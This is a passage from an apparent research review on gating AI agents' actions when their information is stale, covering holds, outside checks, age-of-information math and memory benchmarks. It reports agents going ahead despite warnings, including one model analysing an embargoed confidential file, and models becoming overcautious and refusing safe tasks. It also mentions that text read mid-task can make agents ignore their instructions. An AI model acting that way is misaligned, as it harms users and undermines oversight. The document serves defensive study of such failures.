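A hold also needs a way to end. Without one, a gate could hold an action forever, which would amount to a refusal that nobody had decided on. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, specify what the system must record for each hold:

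| What to record | In the restart example |
|---|---|
| The missing condition | No scan since the door last opened |
| What reopens the case | A new scan arrives |
| A deadline | 11:00 |
| What happens at the deadline | The gate refuses, or passes the request to the supervisor |

A request may also stay unresolved after the deadline, but a missed deadline can never count as authorization. When something reopens the case, the gate has to recheck every condition, including those that were met before. Suppose the new scan shows an empty cage, but an electrician has since started work on the press's power supply. A gate that resumed its old decision would restart the press, because the one missing condition is now met.

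Each condition in this scheme can pass, fail or be unknown, and the gate never treats unknown as a pass. If any condition fails, the gate refuses the request, whatever the other results. If an agent's request refers to an outdated version of the world, the gate holds it, takes a new reading and decides again. Wang, He and colleagues present this as a specification with constructed examples and have no measurements of how well such holds work in practice.

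### Keeping the check outside the model

The easiest way to give a software agent these rules is to write them into the language model's instructions. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think this is inadequate when the stakes are high, because text the agent reads during a task can lead it to ignore its instructions. They would put the check in the surrounding program that carries out the agent's actions. The check then runs every time, whatever the model outputs, and staff can make it stricter for risky tools without changing the model.

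One experiment compared safety instructions with an outside check, using seven models and 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and server maintenance. Instructions alone stopped between 63% and 83% of hazardous actions, depending on the model, while the outside check stopped between 87.5% and 91%. Instructions also made some agents far too cautious. GPT-4o completed 19 of the 24 safe tasks with no safety measures, one with the instructions and 22 with the outside check. But only 24 of the 120 hazardous tasks involved a fact about the current state that the agent hadn't confirmed. The others lacked a required detail or an authorization, so the experiment is mostly evidence for outside checks in general.

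Zheng and colleagues tested stale information more directly. When their guard relied on the version number that the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when the surrounding program supplied the number it had recorded at the read. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different version number from the one it had read. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's new version, so the guard let the write through.

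The agents also repeated unsafe actions after being blocked. They did so after 48.2% of blocks when the notice reported only that the version had changed and included a copy of the data that could be out of date, but after 1.6% when it gave the failed condition and its current value. Including the failed condition therefore reduces repeat attempts, but the guard is still needed to block the rest.

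### The cost and why the strict view accepts it

Supporters of strict blocking accept that it has drawbacks. In Kung and Robinson's method, a transaction that fails validation loses all its work and has to start again. They argue that this should be rare. For an index with 10,000 pages at the lowest level, they calculated a probability below 0.0007 that one insertion would force another to restart. In a busier system, a long transaction could fail repeatedly, so they propose detecting this and making all other transactions wait while it runs.

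Blocking an outdated action doesn't produce the right one. In an experiment in *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), agents that reread the current policy supplied the authorized action in all 120 cases that called for one. Agents that relied on an old policy, and only had their proposals blocked by a gate, supplied it in none. Rereading without a gate still let one wrong action through, so an agent needs both the current policy and a gate.

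The strict rule takes up people's time, too. Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases with two gates, one that voided approvals after relevant changes and one that never rechecked them. The strict gate reduced harmful effects from 15 to 1 among the 23 actions that should not have gone ahead, and the remaining one came from a change after the gate had released the action. It also sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with 5 for the other gate. The researchers wrote the cases themselves and compared the strict gate with a weak alternative, so the reduction in harm is little evidence of what would happen in real workplaces.

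Somebody also has to decide which records each action depends on. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian expect that a small team could write the rules for a fixed set of tools fairly quickly, but that hundreds of different tools would need people with the authority to set policy. Bhadane and colleagues recommend widening the list of dependencies when in doubt, and accept that this means more interventions. A wider list blocks more harmless actions, as Zheng and colleagues' version guard did. Blocking an action can also do harm if somebody is waiting for it. During the AWS outage, the system that launches virtual servers would not use any physical server whose lease had lapsed, which is one reason launches kept failing after DynamoDB recovered.

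The restart example shows why supporters of this view still think the trade is worthwhile. Suppose the door has opened since the last scan, and let q be the probability that somebody is now inside. With the losses used earlier and a perfect scan, scanning again is better than restarting whenever q is above about 1%. A gate that compared expected losses would therefore also block the restart, unless the change was almost certainly harmless. Making an exception for harmless changes requires an estimate of q for each kind of change, and nobody will have one for a change that nobody foresaw.

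## Whether age measures the danger of acting

An age limit is easy to enforce, since the gate only has to compare a time stamp with a clock, but it is harder to choose. Ten minutes is a sensible limit for scans of the cage if restarting becomes too risky when a scan is about that old, and that depends on how often people go in.

Suppose a scan shows an empty cage, and from then on people enter at a constant rate of λ = 0.02 per hour, or once every 50 hours on average. Suppose also that anyone who goes in stays in, so a premise that has become false remains false. In each short interval dt, a premise that is still true fails with probability λ·dt. The probability that it is still true after t hours is then e^(−λt), and the probability that it is false is

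p(t) = 1 − e^(−λt).

This is about 2% after one hour, 18% after ten hours and 63% after fifty. To turn a threshold p* into an age limit, set p(t) equal to p* and solve for t:

t* = −ln(1 − p*) ÷ λ.

For small thresholds this is close to p*/λ. With the losses used so far (100 for an accident, 5 for refusing and 1 for a hold), the thresholds in p become these ages:

| What the gate can do | Restart if the scan is younger than | Refuse if it is older than |
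|---|---|---|
| Act or refuse | 2.6 hours (p = 5%) | 2.6 hours (p = 5%) |
| Also hold for a perfect check | 32 minutes (p = 1.05%) | 80 hours (p = 80%) |
| Also hold for one check that is right 90% of the time | 53 minutes (p = 1.7%) | 14 hours (p = 25%) |

A gate that can get a new scan should rely on the old one for only about a fifth as long as a gate that can't. Under these assumptions, p is 1.3% for the 40-minute-old scan in the first example, so a gate that can only act or refuse should restart the press, while one that can run a perfect check should run it.

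An age limit, like a risk limit, implies a cost for a hold relative to an accident. At an age of ten minutes, p is 0.33%, and a perfect check is worthwhile only if a hold costs about 0.3 instead of 1. A factory that insists on a ten-minute limit acts as if its holds cost about a third of what its accounts show, or as if its accidents were three times worse.

The limit is inversely proportional to λ, so an error in the rate matters as much as an error in the clock. If people enter at a tenth of the usual rate at night, the limit rises from 32 minutes to more than five hours. If they enter at 0.5 per hour around a shift change, it falls to 76 seconds. The rate can also be far above the daily average just before a restart request, because a press often stops when something has jammed, and a jam gives people a reason to go inside. A gate that checks only the scan's age would treat all these cases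 alike.

### When the premise can recover

People who enter a cage usually come out again. Let μ be the rate at which they leave. The probability that somebody is inside, t hours after an "empty" scan, becomes

p(t) = p̄ × (1 − e^(−(λ + μ)t)), with p̄ = λ ÷ (λ + μ).

At first p rises almost as before, but then it levels off at p̄, the long-run share of time that somebody is inside. If visits last an hour on average, μ = 1 and p̄ is 1.96%, close to the 2% used in earlier examples. For a gate that can only act or refuse, p never reaches the 5% threshold, so the gate can use an "empty" scan of any age. For a gate with a perfect check, p reaches the 1.05% threshold after 45 minutes. If visits last half an hour on average, p levels off at 0.99%, and even that gate has no age limit. A scan from last week is no more dangerous to rely on than one from yesterday, because neither adds any information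 beyond the long-run average.

After an "occupied" scan, acting becomes less dangerous as the scan ages. With hour-long visits, p starts at 100% and drops below 80% after 13 minutes, when checking again becomes better than refusing. After about 3.4 hours, p is below 5%.

In *Information Latency*, Subedi and Shrestha (2026) analyze the same two-state process for lenders and insurers. Suppose a lender learns that a borrower has missed payments, which is rare. Soon afterward, the borrower is probably still in trouble. The lender's uncertainty rises until trouble and recovery are equally likely, then falls as recovery becomes more likely. After an "occupied" scan of the cage, uncertainty peaks at about 42 minutes.

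Uncertainty still rises with the age of the information, on average over everything a scan might show. Having the latest entry can't make good decisions worse, because the decision-maker can always ignore it. But a rule that treats age as a measure of danger is unreliable for individual readings, because it doesn't account for what they showed.

### Keeping readings fresh

Research on the age of information is mostly about how to keep that age low, whatever the reading is for. Sun, Uysal-Biyikoglu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Update or Wait* that sending readings without pause can leave the receiver with older information than a policy that sometimes waits.

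In their example, successive readings take 0, 0, 2 and 2 seconds to arrive, and the pattern repeats. A sensor that never waits takes the second reading at the moment the first arrives. Both arrive instantly, so the second is a copy of the first and its fast delivery is wasted. If the sensor waits half a second after each instant delivery, the average age falls from 2 seconds to 1.85. Never waiting is best when every delivery takes the same time, but it does badly when delivery times vary a lot, when slow deliveries come in runs, or when the penalty for age rises steeply.

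Queues are another reason to send less often. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Age of Information Upon Decisions*, derived the average age for a channel where readings arrive at random and queue. If the channel can carry one reading a minute on average, sending one every ten minutes gives an average age of 11 minutes. Sending one every two minutes cuts this to 3.5 minutes. Sending nine every ten minutes raises it above 10 minutes again, because readings wait longer in the queue.

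The age in these formulas is the age at the moment of a decision, which is what matters for a gate. Dong and colleagues proved that making decisions more often does not lower this age when the timing of decisions is independent of the arrival of readings. More decisions then fall just after a reading arrives, but more also fall just before the next one. A gate that holds each request until the next scan arrives does not meet this condition, and it always decides when the scan is as fresh as the network allows.

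Regular scans are also better than irregular ones. If T is the time between readings, Subedi and Shrestha give the average age as

E[T]/2 + Var(T) ÷ (2E[T]).

If updates arrive exactly 30 days apart, the latest one is on average 15 days old when a decision is made. If they arrive at random times that are 30 days apart on average, the latest one is on average 30 days old, because a decision is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. For a cage scanned hourly on average, the latest scan would be more than 32 minutes old for 47% of requests if the scans ran on schedule, and for 59% if they came at random. A supplier who promises only "24 scans a day" has not specified which of these applies.

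### When several sensors must agree

Requiring two sensors to agree before a restart should catch more people, but it also makes the decision rest on older evidence. Once a rule needs several readings, its evidence is as old as the oldest reading it needs. Monzon Baeza (2026), in *Decision Age*, worked out the effect for rules that require any k of n sensors. If every sensor reports once per period P, with delay d and unrelated timing, the average age is

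d + P × k ÷ (n + 1).

When six sensors each report every ten seconds with no delay, the information a rule uses is on average 1.4 seconds old if the rule needs any one sensor, and 8.6 seconds old if it needs all six.

Monzon Baeza also simulated the surveillance of a port, using radar, ship transponders, two cameras, a drone and underwater microphones. With the same sensors and network, the average age of the information rose from 0.75 seconds when any one source was enough to 7.10 seconds when all six had to contribute. The age limit was 6.49 seconds, the time a boat at about 30 knots needs to cover 100 meters. The age never exceeded this limit under rules that needed up to four sources, but it did in 14% of decisions when the rule needed five and in 62% when it needed six.

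Losing a sensor can do more harm than you would expect from how often it sets the age of a decision. Under the five-source rule, the two cameras together set the age of only 2.1% of decisions. But when one camera failed, the share of decisions over the limit rose from 14% to 62%, because the rule then required every remaining source, including the slow ones.

In the port, the limit is based on how quickly the danger can arrive. A factory could set its limit the same way. If the fence is 3 meters from the moving parts and people walk at 1.5 meters per second, nobody who was outside during the scan can reach them in less than two seconds. Within those two seconds, age is an excellent measure of danger, provided the scan was right and nobody runs. The 32-minute limit allows a 1% chance that somebody is inside, whereas the two-second limit is meant to rule that out. Monzon Baeza leaves the choice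 of limit to policy, and no formula for age can determine it.

### How quickly an old snapshot loses value

Moeller and Krishnamachari (2026), in *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions*, compare a fresh view of one place with an older view of the whole network. They measure the value of a view by the share of the loss it removes, compared with deciding without any observations. For a snapshot of age τ, this is

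value when fresh × e^(−2τ/T),

where T is the coherence time, a measure of how slowly the state changes. The best forecast of the current state is the old state multiplied by e^(−τ/T). The 2 in the formula comes from squaring this factor, because the loss is a squared error.

Their example has two sensors with independent signals, each with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The task is to estimate the current average of the two signals, using either one fresh reading or both old ones:

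1. With one fresh reading, the best estimate is half of it. The other half of the average is unknown, so the mean squared error is σ²/4.
2. With both readings from τ seconds ago, the old average is known exactly, but it has since drifted. The average of the two signals has a variance of σ²/2, so the error is (σ²/2) × (1 − e^(−2τ/T)).
3. The fresh reading is better when the old pair's error exceeds σ²/4, which happens when τ is greater than T × ln(2)/2, or about 0.35T.

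If T is an hour, one current reading is better than a complete pair that is more than 21 minutes old. A system that can use both the current reading and the old pair should use all three readings.

The cage follows the same law if the loss is squared error. The formulas in Subedi and Shrestha contain the same factor, with T = 1 ÷ (λ + μ). When visits last an hour, the value of a scan halves about every 20 minutes.

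This doesn't give the gate an age limit, though. Moeller and Krishnamachari assume that actions can take any numerical value, that the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best action, and that actions don't change the environment. The restart gate has only a few choices, its loss jumps from 0 to 100, and starting a press changes the environment.

They also assume that everything in the snapshot decays at the same rate, and they explain what happens when it doesn't. Suppose the total workload of two servers changes slowly, with a coherence time of 60 minutes, while the difference between their workloads changes quickly, with a coherence time of 5 minutes. A ten-minute-old report then keeps 72% of its value for deciding whether to rent a third server, but only 2% for deciding which of the two should get the next job. A single age limit on the report would therefore be wrong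 for at least one of these decisions.

### Old readings that are better than new ones

Yates and colleagues described penalties that can rise but never fall as data ages. But *Timely Communications for Remote Inference* (Shisher, Sun and Hou, 2024) showed that a program that makes predictions from received data can have a larger error with fresh data than with stale data.

Suppose a cleaner is in the cage from 6:00 to 6:10 every morning, and somebody asks for a restart at 6:05. The scan from 5:55 shows an empty cage. Yesterday's 6:05 scan shows the cleaner inside, and it is the better guide even though it is a day old.

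In Shisher and colleagues' analysis, fresher data are better when the data are close to a Markov chain, a sequence in which the present value contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future. The cleaner's routine is far from this, because knowing whether the cage is empty now is little help in working out the time. In the researchers' experiments, the prediction error was up to three times smaller when the sender could choose an older item from a buffer than when it always sent a newly generated one.

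*On the Monotonicity of Information Aging* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for processes whose next value depends on several earlier ones. If the receiver gets enough consecutive readings to cover the process's memory, the error no longer falls with age. An age limit is therefore easier to justify for a gate that uses a short history of scans and the time of day than for one that uses a single scan.

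Another measure counts only the time during which the receiver's picture is wrong. Maatouk and colleagues (2019), in *The Age of Incorrect Information*, multiply a penalty for how long the picture has been wrong by a penalty for how wrong it is. A three-day-old scan of a cage that nobody has entered gets a penalty of zero. This is closer to what matters to the factory, but a gate can't calculate it at restart, because that requires knowing who is in the cage. The measure is more useful afterward, for comparing scanning schedules using a complete record of who was inside and when.

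### Whether the change matters to the action

Even when a gate has confirmed that something changed, the change may not affect whether the action should go ahead. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, give the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund under a £100 limit and then waits for approval. If somebody corrects the customer's name or lowers the limit to £90 in the meantime, the refund is still fine, but it must not go ahead if somebody lowers the limit to £50 or another worker has already paid it. Each of these events changes a version number, so a guard that checks only versions treats them all alike.

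One system records the conditions that justify an action and rechecks those that a change could affect. Its developers ran 210,000 tests comparing it with a rule that discards the plan whenever a version has changed. Neither let an unsafe action through. The version rule discarded the plan in all 84,000 runs with a harmless change, while the condition checks discarded none. The runs repeat only 15 different cases, and the developers wrote both the conditions and the right answers, so the results show that the mechanism works but show little about how often it would help.

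Zheng and colleagues tested the same idea on a real PostgreSQL database in the revised version of their study. For the 16 operations described earlier, they paired harmful changes with harmless ones. For example, a snapshot that is about to go live might fail its validation, or only its audit counter might go up. The team forced each change into the interval between the agent's read and its write, then compared three guards:

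| The guard blocks the write if | Benign blocks, as a share of harmless changes | Operations completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| A database-wide change counter has moved | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record's version number has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| A listed condition is no longer true | 0% | 74.4% |

All three stopped every harmful write in this test, but the guard that checks conditions completed about twice as many operations as the version guard.

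The 100%, 80% and 0% follow almost entirely from how the team built the test. Every harmless change also changed the database-wide counter, and four in five changed the record's version number too. None affected a listed condition. The figures show how each guard responds to a given change, but other databases will have a different mix of changes.

A second experiment varied the share of changes that were harmless. Sixteen programs changed records at random times while agents worked, and each agent took 0.3 seconds between reading and writing. When 10% of the changes were harmless, the version guard needlessly blocked 4.8% of attempts and completed 37.0% safely, compared with 38.8% for the guard that checked conditions. When 70% were harmless, the version guard needlessly blocked 45.5% of attempts and completed 33.5% safely, compared with 77.8% for the guard that checked conditions. The database-wide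 guard completed 3.5%. Checking conditions is therefore much more useful when most changes are harmless than when most are harmful.

Locking the record did even better in the first experiment. The agent's program locked the record before reading it and kept it locked until it had finished writing, so most changes had to wait. The program completed 89.8% of operations with no unsafe writes. But a lock delays everyone else who needs to change the record, so it is impractical if the agent needs an hour to get an approval.

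### What a list of conditions leaves out

The perfect score for condition checks depends on which conditions are listed, and the five unlisted hazards described earlier all got past this guard. Zheng and colleagues also tested the guard with conditions removed. Without the condition on current policy, it let through every harmful policy change. Without the condition on the record's status, it let through 81% of the cases in which the agent had read an outdated status. Removing the integrity condition alone did no harm because another condition caught the same cases, but removing both let some through. Even with the policy condition on the list, the guard missed every harmful policy change when it read the policy from an outdated copy, so condition checks need fresh information too.

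Adding a missing condition may not be enough. In one case, a job could start using a file just before the agent deleted it, so the team made the delete command check the database for references to the file. This worked when the reference was in the database before the command started. When the two operations overlapped, the command deleted the file in all 100 trials because it had checked before the reference appeared. The team had to make both programs take the same lock before looking at the data, which reduced unsafe deletions to zero and added about 0.2 milliseconds to a typical deletion.

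Models sometimes supply wrong version numbers, which weakens version checks, and their stated confidence was no substitute for either kind of check. Zheng and colleagues measured how well confidence separated safe proposals from unsafe ones, using the probability that a randomly chosen safe proposal has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives 50%, and Llama-3.2-3B scored 53.6%. Two of the three main models were also close to chance, and Phi-4-mini was below it. Asking a model several times didn't help much either. When the team used extra checks on proposals where the answers disagreed, 30.7% of actions were unsafe, compared with 30.2% when it used the same number of checks at random. All the answers came from the same outdated record, so they could agree and still be wrong.

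### How complete the list has to be

Lyu and colleagues measured what happens when their system fails to record the one link between a changed fact and the action that depends on it. When they removed this link at random in 1%, 5% and 10% of unsafe cases, the system let through 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of all unsafe cases. Each missing link allowed an unsafe action because no second condition caught the same hazard.

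This makes it possible to calculate how good a list must be. Suppose the factory records every change near the cage after a scan, such as the door opening. Let q be the share of changes that leave somebody inside, and m the share of those that the list of conditions misses. A strict gate scans again after every change, at a cost of 1, and refuses if somebody is inside, for an average loss of 1 + 5q. A gate that checks only the list avoids the scan, but it loses 5 for each dangerous change it catches and 100 for each one it misses. Its average loss is

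5q(1 − m) + 100qm = 5q + 95qm.

The list is better when q × m is below 1/95, or about 1.05%. The threshold is the same as before because an unnoticed danger is another way for the premise to be false.

If 10% of changes are dangerous and an accident costs 100, the list has to catch about nine in ten of the dangerous changes. If an accident costs 1,000, the list has to catch 99 in 100. If only 1% of changes are dangerous and an accident costs 100, the strict gate's scans cost more than they save, even compared with a gate that has no list.

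The factory can estimate q by looking in the cage after a sample of changes. Estimating m is harder, because nothing in the list shows which hazards are missing. A team can test the list with hazards that somebody else invents, as Zheng and colleagues did, but the test will also omit hazards nobody has thought of. Supporters of strict blocking can therefore fairly argue that, until an accident happens, the logs show the same coverage preserved by checking conditions whether or not the list is complete. Supporters of condition checks can answer that version numbers are also incomplete, since the version guard missed two of the five hazards, and that the guard stopped many safe actions.

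Lyu and colleagues propose a compromise. Their system links an action to every record the agent read, including those that may or may not matter. If one of those records changes, the system checks the condition that covers the change. If no condition covers it, the system makes the agent plan again or blocks the action. A missing condition therefore usually causes a needless block instead of an accident, and the team can add conditions for the harmless changes that cause the most blocks. The system still can't react to a change in a record that the agent never read and nobody linked to the action, such as the exhausted quota in Zheng and colleagues' test.

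## Whether confidence falls when information goes stale

A price on abstention and a limit on risk both depend on a score that ranks requests by danger. If a dangerous request and a safe one get the same score, both kinds of gate treat them the same way, whatever the price or limit.

Old records can upset this order because nothing in a record changes as it ages. If a scan put the chance that somebody was in the cage at 0.5%, the record still shows 0.5% four hours later. In Wang and colleagues' example, the confidence in the shipping address had stayed at 0.72 for sixty days.

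Looking a fact up again may not help either. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) describes an agent that stored one sentence saying that the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for Bora-Hansgrohe and a later one saying that he rode for TotalEnergies. When someone asks for Sagan's current team, a search that ranks sentences by similarity to the question scores both about equally, because both name Sagan. Across 468 facts that had changed at least once, the search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time.

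### When a stricter threshold raises accuracy

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, gives the exact condition under which a stricter confidence threshold never lowers accuracy. Let A(t) be the average accuracy of all cases with a confidence of at least t. Then A(t) never falls as t rises if and only if, for every pair of thresholds a < b,

average accuracy of the cases with confidence from a up to b ≤ A(b).

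In words, no band of lower confidence may be more accurate than everything above it.

To prove this, take any two thresholds a < b with some cases between them. Let B be the average accuracy in that band, and let w be the share of the cases above a that are also above b. Then

A(a) = w · A(b) + (1 − w) · B.

1. If B is at most A(b), the right-hand side is an average of A(b) and something no larger. So A(a) is at most A(b), and raising the threshold from a to b doesn't lower accuracy.
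2. If B is greater than A(b), the right-hand side is an average of A(b) and something larger. So A(a) is greater than A(b), and raising the threshold lowers accuracy.

The ranking doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose four equally common confidence levels have accuracies of 70%, 92%, 90% and 98%, from lowest to highest. The middle two are in the wrong order, but every stricter threshold still raises accuracy because 92% is below the 94% average of the two levels above it. A useless score can also meet the condition. If every level has the same accuracy, a stricter threshold leaves accuracy unchanged but reduces coverage.

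Doku concedes that the theorem mostly requires confidence to mean what it should. The theorem is useful because a factory can test its condition on past cases, and it shows how old readings cause harm. Suppose half the restart requests rely on a good sensor and half on a cheap one. When a new scan shows an empty cage, somebody is inside 0.5% of the time with the good sensor and 3% of the time with the cheap one, and the gate bases its confidence on these rates. But the good sensor's last scan is four hours old, while the cheap sensor scans every minute. If people enter at a rate of 0.02 per hour and stay inside, the chance that somebody is in the cage despite the good sensor's empty scan has risen to 8.1%.

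When a gate accepts scans from both sensors, accidents occur in 5.6% of restarts. Raising its confidence threshold so that it accepts only the good sensor's scans halves coverage and increases the accident rate to 8.1%.

### Missing data and drift

Doku mainly claims that confidence works well when uncertainty comes from missing data and badly when it comes from a change in the world. The clearest test uses MovieLens 100K, a public collection of 100,000 film ratings from one to five stars. A program learns from some ratings, predicts others and withholds the predictions with the lowest confidence scores. If the scores work, the error in the remaining predictions should fall as the program withholds more.

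In one version of the test, the program predicts ratings by people it has no data on, and its confidence is the number of earlier ratings of the film. In another, it learns from early ratings and predicts later ones, and its confidence is the number of earlier ratings by the person or of the film, whichever is smaller. The table gives the typical error in stars (the root-mean-square error).

| Share withheld | New people: rating counts | Later ratings: rating counts | Later ratings: recency | Later ratings: five models |
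|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 5% | 1.034 | 1.023 | 1.021 | 1.014 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.017 | 1.008 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.028 | 1.017 | 1.003 |
| 20% | 1.015 | 1.034 | 1.017 | 1.004 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.018 | 1.001 |

As the program withholds more predictions, its error for new people falls at every step. For later ratings, the error falls at first, then rises until it is higher than if the program had withheld nothing. It rises at three of the five steps, the same number as when the program withholds predictions at random. Somebody with hundreds of old ratings gets a high confidence score, even if their taste has changed since.

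Doku also ran a test on hospital records, where missing data seemed to be the main problem. A program assigned 10,000 hospital stays to types of care, and its accuracy rose steadily from 35% to 99% as the threshold increased. At 99% accuracy it handled fewer than 1 in 100 stays, so accuracy can improve steadily and still leave people with nearly all the work.

Resetting the thresholds on recent data did not fix the MovieLens scores. Doku split the later ratings into four blocks and adjusted the thresholds for each block using the previous one. With 15% withheld, the average error was 1.032, compared with 1.028 without the adjustment. Nearly all of that difference came from the first block, which had no earlier block to use. This is expected because a new threshold moves the cutoff in the ranked list without changing the order.

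Two changes to the score largely removed the rise in error, although neither gave a perfectly steady improvement. One used recency, measured by the time since the person's and the film's last ratings and how quickly new ratings were arriving. The other used disagreement among five copies of the program, trained from different random starts, as the measure of uncertainty. Adding the rating counts back to the recency score made it worse than withholding nothing, because the counts dominated the result.

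These differences are small. The rise in error from 1.021 to 1.035 is about a hundredth of a star, though random withholding changed the error by only about 0.004. Doku acknowledges that the evidence on drift comes mainly from this one dataset. It shows that confidence does not always fall when information goes stale, but not how often that happens.

### Agents that go ahead after a warning

Tests of software agents are closer to the gate's problem than film ratings, which involve no action. In AgentAbstain, described earlier, an agent passes a pair of tasks only if it acts in one version and abstains in the other.

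In the test Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, the 17 models correctly handled an average of 80.6% of the tasks they should do, but only 59.1% of those they should decline. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score on pairs, at 59.5%, effectively tied with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Gemini was better at acting (90.5%) than abstaining (65.4%), while Claude was more balanced (76.5% and 79.0%).

The hardest of the eight kinds of task was conflicting evidence, where two sources disagree or a source contradicts the user's request. This is also the kind closest to stale information. The average score on these pairs was 28%, compared with 67% when the agent lacked a tool it needed.

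In 97 of the 263 pairs, the reason to stop appears only during the task, in the output of a tool. For each run on the version in which the agent should stop, Liu and colleagues found the point at which the warning appeared and recorded what the agent did. These are the results for all 1,637 runs and for four of the models:

| Model | Stopped | Saw the warning and went ahead | Never saw the warning | Acted before it appeared |
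|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 models | 62.6% | 27.6% | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.4% | 17.5% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.7% | 28.1% | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.2% | 22.1% | 13.7% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 44.3% | 36.1% | 19.6% | 0.0% |

In about three quarters of the failures (27.6 of 37.4 percentage points), the agent already had the warning and went ahead. Better searching could not have prevented these failures, though it could have helped in the 8.6% of runs where the warning never appeared. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents fail mostly because they don't comply with warnings, rather than because they don't notice them. In one case, GPT-5.4 wrote that a file was confidential and under embargo, then produced an analysis of it anyway.

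"Saw" means only that the warning appeared in a tool's output, though, and an agent can receive a fact without working out what it implies. In another task, location records showed a person on foot at two places about 7 kilometers apart within ten minutes. None of the models examined pointed out that this was impossible. Some of the 27.6% are therefore failures to notice, and the study doesn't separate them from the rest.

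Telling agents to be careful helped those that acted too readily. Liu and colleagues added an instruction to check each request and to refuse or ask if anything was contradictory, unclear or impossible. Gemini 3 Flash's score on pairs rose from 40.1% to 62.9%, higher than any model's score in the main test. Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 59.1% to 51.2% because it declined many tasks it should have done. Its ability to tell apart the two versions in a pair hardly changed, so for this model the instruction worked like a stricter threshold for acting. The team wrote the instruction knowing which kinds of problem the test contained, so an ordinary user might gain less.

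### Memories that a later event makes wrong

The warnings in AgentAbstain are often explicit. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder case, in which a later event makes a memory wrong without anyone mentioning the memory. Suppose a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes, even though the user never withdrew the earlier statement.

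The test has 400 such scenarios, with the two relevant conversations hidden in a long history of unrelated ones. For each scenario, the team asks three separate questions:

- a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work
- a request with a false premise, such as a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day
- an open request, such as a commuting plan for this week.

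The scores below date from May 2026. CUPMem is the team's own prototype and uses the older model GPT-4o-mini. When new information arrives, CUPMem determines which memories are out of date.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Open request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
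| CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

When asked directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually said that the old fact no longer held, but it accepted the same fact in more than three quarters of the requests that assumed it. This matters for a gate because a proposed action is much more like one of those requests than like a direct question. For example, "Restart the press" assumes that the cage is empty.

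Half the scenarios involve a change to the stored fact itself, such as a move to a new city. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines another, as the broken leg does for cycling. Nearly every system did worse on the second half. On direct questions, for example, Gemini scored 92% on the first half and 69% on the second.

Again, finding the new information did not ensure a correct answer. LightMem, a memory system that the team studied closely, retrieved the newer evidence for 67.8% of the open requests, but still answered 78.6% of those incorrectly. *PACE* (2026) similarly found that requests with hidden conflicts remained harder than other requests for its Qwen and GPT systems, even when the researchers supplied the relevant facts.

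STALE and AgentAbstain show that models often behave as though their confidence stays high when information is stale, but neither has models report their confidence, so this evidence is indirect. The closest evidence on confidence itself is Zheng and colleagues' database test, in which confidence separated safe proposals from unsafe ones little better than chance for most of the models.

Later studies have run STALE on other models. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, August 2026) reported 39.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 when it received a short selection of past conversations, and 73.6% when a second stage checked and corrected its answers. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) used only the scenarios in which one change undermines another fact. With its method of checking memories, Gemini 3 Flash scored 88.8%, compared with 70.3% for the best simpler method,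 and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 54.4%, compared with 26.9%. *TRACE* also changed the procedure so that an agent returns to a task after its teammates have altered it, so these scores can't be compared with those from May. The newest models in AgentAbstain are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and later models may do better on both tests.

### Training a better signal

One response is to train a classifier to recognize predictions with unusually large errors, as Doku did on MovieLens. On the training data, the classifier ranked a bad prediction above an ordinary one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On later ratings, this fell to 62%. It fell about as much for new people and new films, so the passage of time wasn't the only cause. Such a classifier learns the features of past mistakes, which future mistakes may not share.

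Disagreement among the five models remained more reliable, and measuring it requires no examples of past mistakes. But five models trained on the same old data can also agree on an outdated answer. Zheng and colleagues found the same problem when they asked one model the same question several times. Disagreement is most useful when the models have different information, such as scans from different sensors.

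A simpler signal is whether the stored records contradict each other. In *StateFuse* (2026), a rule that took the latest entry correctly answered 97.5% of 282 questions with conflicting records. Abstaining on contradictions flagged every conflict but cut accuracy to 64.9%. Contradiction is therefore a poor reason to abstain when the newest entry is usually right. Checking for contradictions also misses changes that nobody has recorded.

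### Adding the date

A date takes almost no space to store and helps a great deal with finding the right record. Murshed took the two sentences most similar to each question and put the newer one first. The current fact then came first for 92.5% of questions, up from 46.4%.

The improvement didn't reliably lead to better answers. The old sentence still appeared beside the new one, and one of the two language models tested did worse with the reordered pair than with the original search results. Murshed also compared two systems that returned the same sentence first for every question but differed in whether outdated versions followed it. When the sentences had no dates, the share of correct answers differed by 29.5 percentage points for one model and 65.6 for the other. So it seems better to remove the outdated version than to rank it lower.

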